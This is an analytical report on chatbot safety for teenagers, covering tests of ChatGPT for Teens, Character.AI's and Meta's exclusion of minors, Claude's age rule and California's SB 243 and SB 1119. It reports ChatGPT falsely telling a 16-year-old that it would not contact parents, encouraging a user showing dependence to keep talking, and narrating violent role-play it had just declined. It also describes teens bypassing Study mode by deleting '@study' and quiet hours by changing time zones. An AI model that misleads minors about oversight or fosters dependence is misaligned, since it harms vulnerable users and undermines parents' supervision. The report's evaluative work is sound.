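0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

On matched prompts, the average reading grade level rose from 8.1 to 9.7. An increase of 0.1 syllables per word adds more than a grade, and ChatGPT had begun to use terms such as "phantosmia", which means smelling something that isn't there. The formula doesn't measure whether a teenager understands the text, but a frightened 13-year-old could well struggle with such a word.

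In one of the clearest breaches of OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT removed a tester's disclosures from its memory. The tester had described hearing voices and going three days without sleep, then claimed it was a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT still recommended speaking to an adult. In another conversation about psychosis, the service interrupted the user with a prompt to choose which of two replies they preferred.

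### No alerts on new accounts, and no switch to the teen version

Testers created more than a dozen new accounts to find out what triggers a parental alert, and linked each to a parent before starting to chat. They posed as four invented teenagers aged 13 to 17. One was suicidal, one was harming herself and two had eating disorders. Every conversation included explicit disclosures, but none produced an alert, either within the hour that OpenAI aims for or later.

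The Institute received four alerts during its wider mental-health tests, all on accounts that testers had used for weeks. One account in the first round received two alerts, the first three hours after the first serious disclosure and the second three days after it. By the end of that round, testers had sent that account 990 prompts, 541 of which called for a crisis resource. One account in the second round received an alert about self-harm and another about disordered eating, each within an hour of testing on that subject. These alerts didn't include the time of the conversation, and OpenAI sent no more when testers continued.

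Common Sense Media concluded that alerts appear to depend on accumulated history rather than on how serious a message is. When OpenAI reviewed the draft, it offered another explanation: accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts can start. OpenAI later added this to its help page. The Institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than three hours and some for less, and it kept its conclusion.

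OpenAI's explanation weakens the result but does not invalidate it. Suppose there were 12 accounts, all eligible for alerts. If each had a probability *r* of producing an alert, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − *r*)¹². This falls below 5% once *r* exceeds 22%, so the system would almost certainly have been missing most of these crises. If only six accounts were eligible, the limit would be 39%, and alerts on accounts like these would still be far from reliable.

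The explanation based on history is less certain. The accounts that produced alerts contained more sensitive conversations, but they had also been linked for much longer and were paid, whereas the new ones were free. Testers could separate these possibilities by linking several accounts of each type, using some only for homework for a month, and then sending the same explicit message from all of them. Until someone does this, it is unclear whether a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time after months of homework questions would trigger an alert.

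ChatGPT may also mislead teenagers about the alerts. It told a tester using a 16-year-old's linked account that it wouldn't contact the parents, although alerts were on. A teenager who believed this might say more than they otherwise would, and might lose trust in the service if OpenAI then notified a parent.

The alerts and the teen version can't help a minor whom ChatGPT treats as an adult. For seven days, testers used accounts that listed their age as 19 to discuss puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework, during and after school hours. They eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT repeated that age in its replies, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teen version or asked for proof of age.

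Fowler (2026), of the Institute, argues in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that seven days is too long for a child to go without the protections. OpenAI has told Axios that recognising a minor can take up to two weeks, so some of these accounts might have switched later. The test doesn't give an error rate for established accounts, which offer much more evidence of age. But it shows that the model and the age-prediction software can classify the same user differently. Parents who see ChatGPT address their child as a 13-year-old might reasonably assume that the teen protections are on.

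### Role-play and talking like a friend

ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play, both before and after the launch. It was less consistent when a tester acted as if the tester and ChatGPT were already a couple. It answered as a partner would when asked, "Are you cheating on me?" A filter that looks for romantic requests can miss conversations in which the user assumes the relationship already exists.

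ChatGPT had more trouble refusing violent role-play. In one case it declined to act out a scene with a woman threatening to harm herself with a gun, then narrated the scene in the next sentence. In another it promised to keep a carnival shooting non-graphic and played a father protecting his daughter. OpenAI's rules forbid first-person violent role-play even when it isn't graphic, although that reply would be unobjectionable in many novels for teenagers.

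The launch made little difference to how ChatGPT talked about itself. Most replies to the 168 prompts about friendship and development were functionally the same in both rounds, and some were nearly word-for-word identical. ChatGPT named a favourite colour and described what it was "especially into doing with people". When a tester wrote that friends were worried about how much the tester talked to it, ChatGPT took the concern seriously but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

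Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who advises the Institute, told Fowler that teenagers are especially sensitive to this style because feeling understood and having a sense of belonging are so rewarding at their age. A chatbot that is always available and agreeable is also easier to talk to than friends or family.

The Institute applies this concern broadly, counting phrases such as "I understand" and "I'm glad you told me" as implying feelings, even in a conversation about mental health. A school counsellor would use the same phrases to make a teenager less ashamed of asking for help, and a teenager who got a colder reply might leave before reaching the advice to tell an adult. The remark about not having to stop is harder to defend, because it responded to a possible sign of dependence by encouraging the teenager to carry on.

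ChatGPT also treated risks from itself differently from risks posed by other people. It reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when a tester described a stranger online or an aggressive brother, but rarely when the tester had a crush on ChatGPT or wanted to talk to it all night. OpenAI could have the model give the same advice in both situations.

These results may understate how personal ChatGPT can become, because testers used its default style and tone. At the launch, the Youth AI Safety Institute noted that teenagers can make ChatGPT friendlier, warmer and more enthusiastic, and questioned whether this fits OpenAI's rules against encouraging dependence.

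### Homework, breaks and personal data

Study mode worked when the teenager wanted it to, but ChatGPT for Teens often displayed a pop-up with the option "Show me the answer", even with Study mode on. The pop-up appeared in 43% of replies to the linked 13-year-old's account during Study Hours, and in 90% of replies to the unlinked 17-year-old's account.

During Study Hours, ChatGPT puts "@study" at the start of the teenager's message. Testers could leave Study mode by deleting this once per chat, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment. With Study mode off, a homework reminder appeared in 91% of runs, but ChatGPT still completed all 80 assignments. Before the launch, it had completed about 80% of assignments.

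OpenAI defends the pop-up as giving teenagers a say in how they learn. The argument has some merit, because a student who has already tried a problem may learn from seeing the solution. Still, the tests show that a parent can't rely on Study Hours to stop a teenager from copying an answer. Because the testers always wanted the finished work, their results don't show how often ordinary students skip to the answer or whether those who do learn less.

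Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch, each in a single chat of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions split across several chats, which suggests that the software tracks the length of a chat rather than the time spent using ChatGPT. Quiet hours blocked the service, but a teenager could get around them by changing the device's time zone.

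Common Sense Media's privacy reviewers found few differences between the protections for teenagers' data and those for adults'. Personalised advertising was on by default in new teen accounts, although testers saw no advertisements on free accounts registered to 13-year-olds. They did see product recommendations with photographs, prices and links. OpenAI's comparison sheet, *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, states only that advertisements are "not currently shown to teens", and Common Sense Media wants a binding promise instead.

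### How far to trust the results

As in the 2025 watchdog test, adults posed as teenagers, so the percentages do not estimate how often ChatGPT fails actual users. Real teenagers may hint at a problem for weeks, or mention it only once, between unrelated questions.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of the teen settings. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that the company began rolling out a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on July 9, four days before the first round of tests. If that rollout was still under way, the early and late tests may have reached different models. The Institute acknowledges that changes to the model between July and September could explain some of the differences. To measure the effect of ChatGPT for Teens alone, OpenAI would have to run the same model on the same prompts with the teen settings on and off.

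Another weakness is that hundreds of mental-health prompts went through very few accounts with memory on, so earlier conversations could have influenced later replies. The accounts in the two rounds also had different histories. Spreading the prompts over many fresh accounts would have been better, though it would have cost more and wouldn't have tested how ChatGPT responds to a user with earlier conversations.

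The Institute didn't calculate how often its scorers agreed. This matters little when checking for a hotline number, but much more when judging whether a reply implies feelings. All the accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the researchers didn't test voice conversations, image generation or group chats.

The Institute receives money from philanthropists and from the AI industry, including makers of some products it tests. Its parent organisation has also worked with OpenAI on a ballot measure in California. These ties might encourage lenient ratings, but a campaign group also has reasons to publicise failures. The Institute says it has full editorial control, and it let OpenAI check the draft for factual errors but not change the findings. Readers can judge many of the results without trusting its motives. For example, anyone with a teen account can try deleting "@study".

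Nobody measured whether ChatGPT for Teens affects teenagers' health, friendships or schoolwork. The rise in advice to tell an adult could partly make up for the fall in hotline referrals, because a hotline number helps only if someone uses it, and some teenagers may find advice to tell a parent more useful. These results don't show how much it makes up for the fall.

OpenAI could help settle some of these questions. The system cards for its new models now include evaluations of the models' replies to under-18s on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. These evaluations cover difficult cases, but they don't measure whether alerts arrive or age prediction works. Common Sense Media welcomes the evaluations and also asks for safety data on each feature.

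### Other tests, and the call to exclude teenagers

ChatGPT's refusals in 2026 contrast markedly with earlier results, which suggests that it has improved at withholding dangerous help. Altiorem's *Fake friend* summarises a 2025 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, in which 638 of 1,200 responses (53%) were harmful, including 66% of responses to prompts about eating disorders. That test used different prompts and collected responses through OpenAI's API, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't measure the improvement precisely.

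In November 2025, Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude. Harrison Dupré, in *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens*, reports that their performance worsened in longer conversations. ChatGPT and the other chatbots handled single, explicit messages about suicide better than signs of illness scattered over a conversation. Common Sense Media (2025) calls these signs "missed breadcrumbs", and found that chatbots often offered a medical explanation when they should have recognised a psychiatric emergency.

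Common Sense Media's ratings are only roughly comparable, because it tested the products at different times and has since expanded its methods. Its Youth AI Safety Institute lists Claude as a moderate risk and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, as unacceptable. Common Sense Media rated Gemini's teen version high risk and Meta AI unacceptable. ChatGPT's overall rating went from high risk in October 2025 to unacceptable a year later. This doesn't mean that ChatGPT became more dangerous, because the new rating also covers mental-health support, which Common Sense Media had already rated unacceptable in a separate assessment.

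Some specialised products alert parents faster. The Institute found that AI mental-health apps designed for teenagers led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of an explicit disclosure. These apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT, which has more than a billion a week, and their users expect them to watch for crises. OpenAI would face many more false alarms, but the comparison shows that much faster alerts are possible.

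Common Sense Media bases its overall rating on how severe and how likely each harm is, rather than averaging the results, so a frequent failure in a life-threatening situation outweighs good results elsewhere. On this basis it wants OpenAI to stop marketing ChatGPT for Teens and limit ChatGPT to adults until independent tests show that the protections work. OpenAI argues that teenagers should be able to learn and create with AI, with safeguards suited to their age.

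If OpenAI closed the accounts of users who admit to being under 18, some would sign up again as adults and lose the teen version's content limits and any alerts to a parent. Common Sense Media therefore proposes treating everyone as a minor until they prove otherwise. This would be much more effective at keeping minors out of adult accounts, but it would require the universal age check that OpenAI has tried to avoid.

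## Services that shut minors out: Character.AI, Meta's characters and Claude

Character.AI has already tried a narrower version of the exclusion that Common Sense Media wants from OpenAI. On October 29, 2025, it announced that people under 18 would lose open-ended chat, in which users can write anything to an invented character, with no fixed plot or end. Meta withdrew its AI characters from teenagers three months later. Anthropic, which makes Claude, doesn't allow minors to use it at all.

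### How Character.AI ended open-ended chat

Character.AI phased out minors' chats over four weeks. It immediately limited minors to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit until chat ended completely by November 25, according to The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, gives the same end date in its guide to the service.

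The decision followed a growing number of lawsuits by families, including Garcia's. Karandeep Anand, the chief executive at the time, told *The New York Times* that for teenagers "chatbots are not the way for entertainment" (quoted in *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*). This was a considerable change for a company that had marketed its characters as entertainment.

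Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI promised to replace chat with ways to create videos, stories and streams with the characters. Minors could still generate images, within safety limits, and reread their old conversations, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*.

A story with a plot gives a teenager less opportunity than an open-ended chat to confide in a character every night. How much less depends on how freely the user can write and how the character responds. State attorneys general later complained that the ban did not cover the Stories feature.

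### How it decides who is a minor

Character.AI built its own age-prediction software. It estimates age from the types of character a user talks to and other information from the site and outside companies. Anand said it also analyses chats and connected accounts, according to Futurism. The choice of character is a clue that ChatGPT mostly lacks, although some adults also like characters from high-school dramas.

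Anyone the software classifies as a minor immediately loses open-ended chat and has to prove their age to get it back. Persona runs the check, as it does for OpenAI. It asks for a selfie first and for an identity document only if the selfie is inconclusive. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that Character.AI says it never sees the document.

On November 25, the day chat was due to end for minors, this check was available only in the United States, and not yet to everyone there. Some adults whom the software had misjudged could not submit an ID, and Character.AI told them to contact support. An adult in another country could therefore lose the main function of the service with no quick way to get it back. Sending documents to support staff is also risky, as the theft from Discord showed.

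Character.AI has published little that would help outsiders judge the software, and it has not released an error rate or the results of appeals. In October 2025 Anand put monthly users at about 20 million, with fewer than 10% giving an age under 18. Company records showed more than 21.6 million US accounts created by March 13, 2025, of which more than 2.1 million, or about 9.7%, had a declared age under 18. Both percentages rely on self-declared ages, so they miss minors who claimed to be adults.

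### The bankruptcy and the minors' conversations

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, less than a year after the ban. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties, and warned that the platform would close if nobody bought it. Losing minors probably does not fully explain the bankruptcy, since fewer than a tenth of users had declared themselves under 18, although those users may have spent more time on the service than most.

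Two days later, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the bankruptcy court what they would expect of a buyer. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarises their objections to relying on the existing ban. The ban applies only to users whom the company correctly identifies as minors, and minors can get around it. It is also voluntary, so a new owner could reverse it. A bill in the US Congress would remove that choice by banning AI companions for minors.

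The attorneys general listed nine conditions, including age checks that don't rely only on a stated birth date, restrictions on minors' open-ended chats, and a chance for all users to delete their data before a sale. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that a draft sale contract published in November contained none of them.

The company then chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the initial bidder, one day after the firm registered in Delaware, and asked the court to keep the name of its financial backer secret. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the proposed agreement would have let the buyer use or resell users' data without new restrictions. Besides the chats, the data included IP addresses and internal risk scores for users the company had flagged.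 By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale.

On December 2, Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will keep the service running but will not receive the accounts or associated data of users under 18. The court still has to approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8.

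This promise can protect only the minors whom Character.AI has identified. A child mistaken for an adult could use the adult service, and their conversations would also be included in the sale. The attorneys general argue that poor age checks from 2022 through 2025 probably led Character.AI to classify many minors' data as adults'. If 5% of the 19.5 million US accounts without a declared age under 18 belonged to minors, the buyer would receive the conversations of about 975,000 minors, less any whom the company has since identified.

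Under the sale terms, minors who gave their true age will apparently lose the old chats they can still read, unless Character.AI makes another arrangement. Anyone who wants to keep a copy would need to download it before the sale closes, which the company expects to happen around December 31.

### Meta's guidelines and the pause

Meta lets users of its apps talk to AI characters as well as to a general assistant, Meta AI. In August 2025, Reuters reported on leaked internal guidelines that allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the guidelines were genuine. It removed the passages that allowed these conversations, which it said were mistakes that contradicted its policies.

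The guidelines don't show how often Meta's chatbots spoke to children in this way. They are still more worrying than a single bad reply, which might result from a model failing to follow its rules. Meta's written rules permitted the behaviour, so following them would not have protected children.

Meta first planned to keep the characters and give parents more control. In October 2025 it announced tools that would let parents switch off teenagers' private chats with the characters (Fortune, 2025). On January 23, 2026, before those tools were ready, Meta announced that it would pause teenagers' access to the characters. The pause applied worldwide (Diallo, 2026, *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*). It covered anyone whose stated birth date made them under 18 and anyone Meta suspected of being a teenager based on its age-prediction software. Teenagers could still use Meta's general assistant.

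Meta was developing new characters for adults and teenagers, and a spokesperson told The Verge that it did not want to build the parental controls twice. That explains why Meta didn't add controls to the old characters, but not why it withdrew those characters in the meantime. Legal pressure may have contributed, because a trial in New Mexico over the sexual exploitation of children on Meta's platforms was due to begin within days, and Meta faced another trial in Los Angeles over harm to children.

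The planned teenage characters would keep to subjects such as education, sport and hobbies. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta gave no date for them, and it is unclear whether teenagers have regained access since.

Leaving the assistant available to minors makes sense if the danger comes mainly from characters designed to form relationships. But a general assistant can also play a character or talk like a friend, as ChatGPT for Teens sometimes did in tests, so how well a ban on characters protects minors depends on how the assistant behaves.

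### Claude and the difference between a rule and its enforcement

Anthropic requires every Claude user to be at least 18. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), published in March, found that users still reported their own ages and that relatively few teenagers used Claude directly. The low number could mean that the rule works or that teenagers prefer ChatGPT.

To enforce the rule, Anthropic uses software to flag users who say in a conversation that they are minors, and it disables accounts that it finds to belong to minors. In December 2025 it was also developing a way to recognise subtler signs that a user is a minor. According to Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction*, Claude's mobile app in some US states also receives an age signal from the app store and blocks anyone the store identifies as under 18. That signal would not stop a minor from signing up for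 Claude on the web.

A June 2026 change to Anthropic's privacy policy also lets the company demand proof of age or identity "in certain circumstances", according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5*.

| | Character.AI | Meta's AI characters | Claude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What minors lose | Open-ended chat | All AI characters | The whole service |
| What minors keep | Stories, images and, for now, old chats | Meta's AI assistant | Nothing |
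| How the company finds them | Stated age and age prediction | Stated age and age prediction | Stated age, remarks in conversations and, in some US states, app-store signals |

A rule that exists only in the terms of service costs little and protects users' privacy. It doesn't mistake adults for minors or require photographs, but it keeps out only minors who are honest about their age or unwilling to break the rule. It can also help the company more than the child, as when OpenAI cited its parental-consent rule against the Raine family.

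Enforcing the rule by detection catches some minors who lie about their age, but brings back the errors and loss of privacy that come with age prediction. Misflagging an adult is also a more serious mistake when the adult loses the whole service instead of being moved to a teen version. In the earlier example, missing a minor was nine times as bad as misflagging an adult, which gave a threshold of 10%. If exclusion makes misflagging an adult three times as bad as before, the ratio falls to three and the threshold rises to 25%. An adults-only service therefore has a reason to require stronger evidence before it acts, which would lead it to miss more minors.

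Claude has no teen settings for the minors it fails to detect, but Common Sense Media still rates it as less risky for teenagers than ChatGPT for Teens. The ratings are only roughly comparable. Anthropic also licenses Claude to other companies, so a teenager barred from Claude's own app may still use the model in another company's product.

### Getting back in, or going elsewhere

There is little good evidence on how many minors still use Character.AI's open-ended chat. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the service, describes enforcement as weak and false ages as easy to enter. Its evidence that minors still have access is anecdotal and comes partly from TikTok, where young people share their characters and funny conversations. A video doesn't establish the poster's age or whether the chat took place after the ban.

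A better test would be to open new accounts with a stated adult age, use them as a 14-year-old would, and record how long each keeps access to open-ended chat. This would measure how easily real teenagers could get back in, though not how many try.

Other minors may move to a different service. Some websites already steer dissatisfied users to rivals with weaker checks. RoboRhythms' *Character AI ID Verification. Here Is What Really Happens to Your Data*, a promotional blog post, explains Character.AI's identity check and then recommends a competitor, Candy AI, with the line "No government ID required." The recommendation is aimed at people who want to avoid the check, many of whom are probably adults who object to handing over a document.

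A technically confident teenager could also download an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can copy, and run it on a home computer. No operator would then see the conversation, so nobody could check the user's age, add a hotline number or alert a parent. There are no reliable figures on how many minors do this, but it takes more effort than opening an app, which probably limits the number.

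Researchers could estimate how far the ban pushed minors to other companion apps by comparing 16- and 17-year-olds, who lost open-ended chat, with 18- and 19-year-olds, who didn't. Suppose the share using another companion app rose from 10% to 16% in the younger group after the ban and from 10% to 12% in the older group. The ban would then account for a rise of about 4 percentage points, assuming that use in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Traffic figures for rival apps would not be enough on their own, because those apps might be growing for other reasons.

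### What happens when a companion disappears

The ban might feel like a loss to a teenager who thought of a character as a close friend, while one who used Character.AI to invent adventure stories could switch to a game. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that before the ban took effect, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that some minors might harm themselves and asked the state to issue a public service announcement. The company replied that it had consulted experts in teenagers' online safety, reduced chat time gradually, and given users lists of other forums and mental-health resources.

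*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of such losses. It covers 30 cases, across 19 platforms, in which a company changed or ended a companion service between February 2023 and May 2026. For each case, it uses earlier posts in the service's Reddit community to estimate what users would have written without the change, and compares this with what they wrote. It also uses posts from other communities to account for wider trends.

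Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief rose immediately after the changes. Several of these increases were larger when the company removed more of the functions that sustained the relationship or gave users less help with the transition.

These results show that distress is possible, but they probably exaggerate the effect on the average user, because people who are upset have more reason to post on Reddit than people who delete the app without minding. For changes that left the companion accessible, Do and colleagues also included only cases with a documented negative reaction, which excluded changes that users accepted quietly. Most importantly, an increase in posts about suicide does not establish an increase in suicide attempts, and the study did not follow individual minors.

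*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as likely to come from teenagers. Some posters said age restrictions took away a way of coping, and they wanted more time to adjust. Others described finding comfort, exploring their identity and practising for real relationships, but also dependence, disrupted schoolwork and unwanted sexual role-play. In one account, a chatbot continued sexual role-play after the user said they were underage.

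The researchers could not verify anyone's age. When they tested the language model on 1,000 posts, it flagged 74% of those that people had attributed to teenagers, and 95% of the posts it flagged matched that human judgement. The findings describe some young users' experiences but don't show how common they are.

Research on Replika, an app in which each user has one companion, suggests that users can mourn a chatbot even when it remains available. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a comparison of Reddit posts before and after Replika removed erotic role-play. The posts became sadder, and some users wrote as if the companion's whole personality had gone. In another study by the same team, users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, and only a pet ranked higher. However, people often predict their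 own feelings poorly.

Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which a warning before the end of an immersive conversation reduced feelings of loss, especially among strongly attached users. This gives some support to Character.AI's notice period and falling time limits. Letting minors reread their chats may also have eased the loss, although it could have made moving on harder for some.

*“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of companion users' online communities, found more closure among people who had ended the relationship themselves. Users who thought a change might be reversible tended to keep trying to restore the old companion. On that evidence, Meta's open-ended pause may be harder on teenagers attached to a character than a clear ending, unless the new characters arrive soon. A service could instead let each minor choose a final day within a fixed period and write a last conversation,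 while making clear that access will not return.

### Whether exclusion is better than a teen version

Supporters of exclusion argue that companies should show that companion chatbots are safe for minors before offering them, and that no company has done so. Character.AI had a restricted version for teenagers before the ban, but Common Sense Media still rated the service an unacceptable risk for them. The failures of ChatGPT for Teens in crisis conversations strengthen the argument, because OpenAI had far more money and outside advice than most companion services do.

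The distress of teenagers who lose a companion chatbot is evidence for shutting minors out as well as against it. A chatbot whose loss causes grief may have become too important in the teenager's life, and waiting would probably make the eventual loss worse. This is a stronger reason to keep new minors out than to suddenly cut off those who are already attached. A company could close sign-ups to minors immediately and give existing underage users several months to leave.

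The standard of proof can also be too strict. A company can test a new version with adults who pose as teenagers, but it can't learn how the product affects real teenagers unless some of them use it. Small supervised trials, with parents' consent and a clinician on call, would provide that evidence without opening the service to millions.

Opponents say bans remove benefits along with risks. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, calls age verification and blanket bans ineffective and favors parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. These alternatives also lack good evidence that they protect children, but they would preserve the comfort and practice that some teenagers report getting from chatbots.

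Displacement can make a ban counterproductive even if it keeps every minor out of the original service. Let *m* be the share of excluded minors who continue similar chats elsewhere or return with a false age, and let *r* be the danger of those chats compared with the ones they lost. If the original danger is 1, the danger that remains is

*m* × *r*.

If 40% of the minors continue and the new chats are twice as dangerous, the ban reduces the total danger by 20%. If 60% continue, the ban increases it by 20%. Nobody has measured either quantity for Character.AI. The calculation also leaves out any help the minors lose, which would weaken the case for a ban, and any benefit to children who would otherwise have started using the service, which would strengthen it.

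Banning minors from open-ended companion characters is easier to defend than banning them from all chatbots. A teenager barred from these characters can still use an assistant for help with algebra or to find a clinic. Companion characters are also the most likely to encourage attachment, and the evidence that they benefit some users comes mainly from those users' own reports.

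## California's two companion-chatbot laws

California lets minors use companion chatbots but regulates how operators treat them. Its first law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. The second, SB 1119, is named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It goes much further, and most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027.

### What SB 243 required

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot, however it is marketed, as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several conversations. It excludes customer service bots, some video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants. *SB 1119* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), a staff analysis for California legislators, concludes that ChatGPT and Gemini can qualify because they use emotional language and can recall earlier chats. In *Adam's Law*, a guide from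 the law firm ZwillGen, Eichen and Leong (2026) also expect the definition to cover some general assistants.

Some of SB 243's duties protect users of every age. An operator must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. The operator must also have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and must publish details of the protocol. From July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post data from the reports online. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

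Three further duties apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor. The operator must disclose that the user is talking to AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly encouraging sexual conduct.

Lawyers call this standard "actual knowledge." It gives operators an incentive not to check for minors, because a company that never looks will know of few minors and owe these duties to few. The break reminder would also rarely appear, since very few teenagers use ChatGPT for three hours at a stretch.

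### From a veto to Adam's Law

In 2025 the legislature also passed AB 1064, which would have barred operators from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or sexual interactions. Almost any language model can produce such a reply occasionally, so a strict reading could have kept minors off nearly all chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill for this reason, warning of an unintended "total ban", and promised to work on a replacement. Early in 2026, Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots and children. A coalition of child safety and civil society groups objected to OpenAI helping to write its own rules, and the advocacy group Children Now found "numerous loopholes" in the measure. Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the effort, and legislators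 used the measure's framework as a starting point for SB 1119.

The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children* (Office of Senator Steve Padilla), a press release from the bill's three authors. Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets several starting dates, and a related law on age signals adds others.

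| Date | What changes |
| --- | --- |
| January 1, 2027 | Operators must determine users' ages or protect everyone as a child. New phones and computers must ask for the user's age. SB 243's three duties toward known minors end |
| July 1, 2027 | Most of SB 1119's protections for children begin. Devices set up before 2027 must let an adult enter the user's age |
| January 1, 2028 | The attorney general must have a complaint system for the public. Operators must have tested their safety controls with children and parents |
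| January 1, 2029 | Large operators must have completed their first audit |
| January 1, 2032 | Smaller operators lose their exemption from audits |

These dates appear to leave a gap, because SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors six months before most of their replacements start. From January through June 2027, neither law would require break reminders for minors or measures to keep sexually explicit images from them, although the suicide protocol would still apply. The legislature may not have intended this. An operator that already sends the reminders has little reason to stop for six months.

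### Age signals from phones and computers

SB 1119 lets operators either determine each user's age or give all users the protections meant for children. The second option avoids age checks at first, but adults would get a chatbot with no memory and a limit of two hours a day. The operator could lift those restrictions only for people it actually knew to be adults, so it would probably end up checking many users' ages.

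An operator that chooses to determine ages must start with the age signal created by the Digital Age Assurance Act, which California passed in 2025 and amended in September 2026. GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) gives the amended text. When someone sets up a phone or computer, the operating system asks for the main user's age or birth date. A parent is supposed to answer for a child. The system converts the answer into one of four ranges: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.

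A chatbot company must request a signal giving the user's age range when the user downloads and opens its app. The signal doesn't reveal the user's name or birth date. From then on, the law treats the company as knowing the user's age range, even if it deliberately ignores the signal, so the company has much less to gain by not looking for minors. The same rule applies when the user logs in to the company's website from the same device.

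The Act doesn't require anyone to check the age given at setup, so a 13-year-old who sets up a second-hand phone alone can claim to be 40. A child who borrows a parent's tablet will appear as an adult, because the age signal describes the device's main user. The Act also exempts operating systems whose licences let anyone copy and modify them, including most versions of Linux.

An operator can't rely on the signal when it has "clear and convincing" internal information that the user's age is different. The Act gives examples, such as an age that a parent supplied for a child's account, but doesn't mention age prediction. A prediction might often be too weak to count. Suppose 2% of the accounts with an adult signal belong to minors, and use the earlier invented rates of 90% of minors caught and 5% of adults misflagged. The share of flagged accounts that belong to minors is then

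0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98),

or about 27%. Nearly three quarters of the people flagged would be adults, as their phones had correctly indicated. A user who writes that they are 13 provides stronger evidence, although people also write such things as jokes or in fiction. If courts accept it as clear and convincing, an operator could no longer leave that user in the adult version, as OpenAI did in the Youth AI Safety Institute's test.

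### The fallback for websites

When a signal can't establish a user's age, SB 1119 requires the operator to apply the standard in SB 976, California's 2024 law on addictive social media feeds. Under that standard, the operator must reasonably determine that the user is not a minor. This requirement will matter most for people who use a chatbot in a browser.

The attorney general has to define what counts as a reasonable determination. The California Department of Justice's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in May, would let a company choose its own method as long as the method gave consistent, testable results. The company would have to offer appeals, guard against evasion, and treat a user identified as a minor in its app as a minor on its website too. It would also have to publish a figure for how well the method identifies minors. If this duty carries over to chatbots,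 OpenAI might have to release the kind of error rate it has so far kept private.

Eichen and Leong note that the draft accepts facial age estimation, identity documents and cryptographic proofs, among other methods, but rejects self-declaration. The system therefore treats self-declared ages inconsistently. If a teenager enters a false birth date on a chatbot's website, the operator can't rely on it. But if the teenager enters the same date while setting up a phone, the operator receives a signal that the user is an adult and, as the California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons* explains, normally doesn't need another check. One argument for the difference is that a parent is more likely to be present when a child gets a phone than when the child opens a website.

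The rules are due by January 1, 2027, but the California Department of Justice was still reviewing public comments in late November, according to its page *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026). A second state office then has up to 30 working days to review the rules. If it takes all 30 days, operators will have to begin determining ages before they know which methods California accepts.

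The draft also contains a restriction that may conflict with SB 1119. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a US think tank, points out that the draft lets companies use age-check data only to comply with SB 976, while SB 976 itself also lets them use it to comply with other applicable laws. Meta might therefore be unable to reuse an Instagram age check for its chatbot and have to ask the same teenager for another selfie. The department could fix this by adding the statute's wording on other applicable laws to the draft.

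### Limits that only a parent can change

From July 2027, an operator that allows minors must apply four default settings to their accounts:

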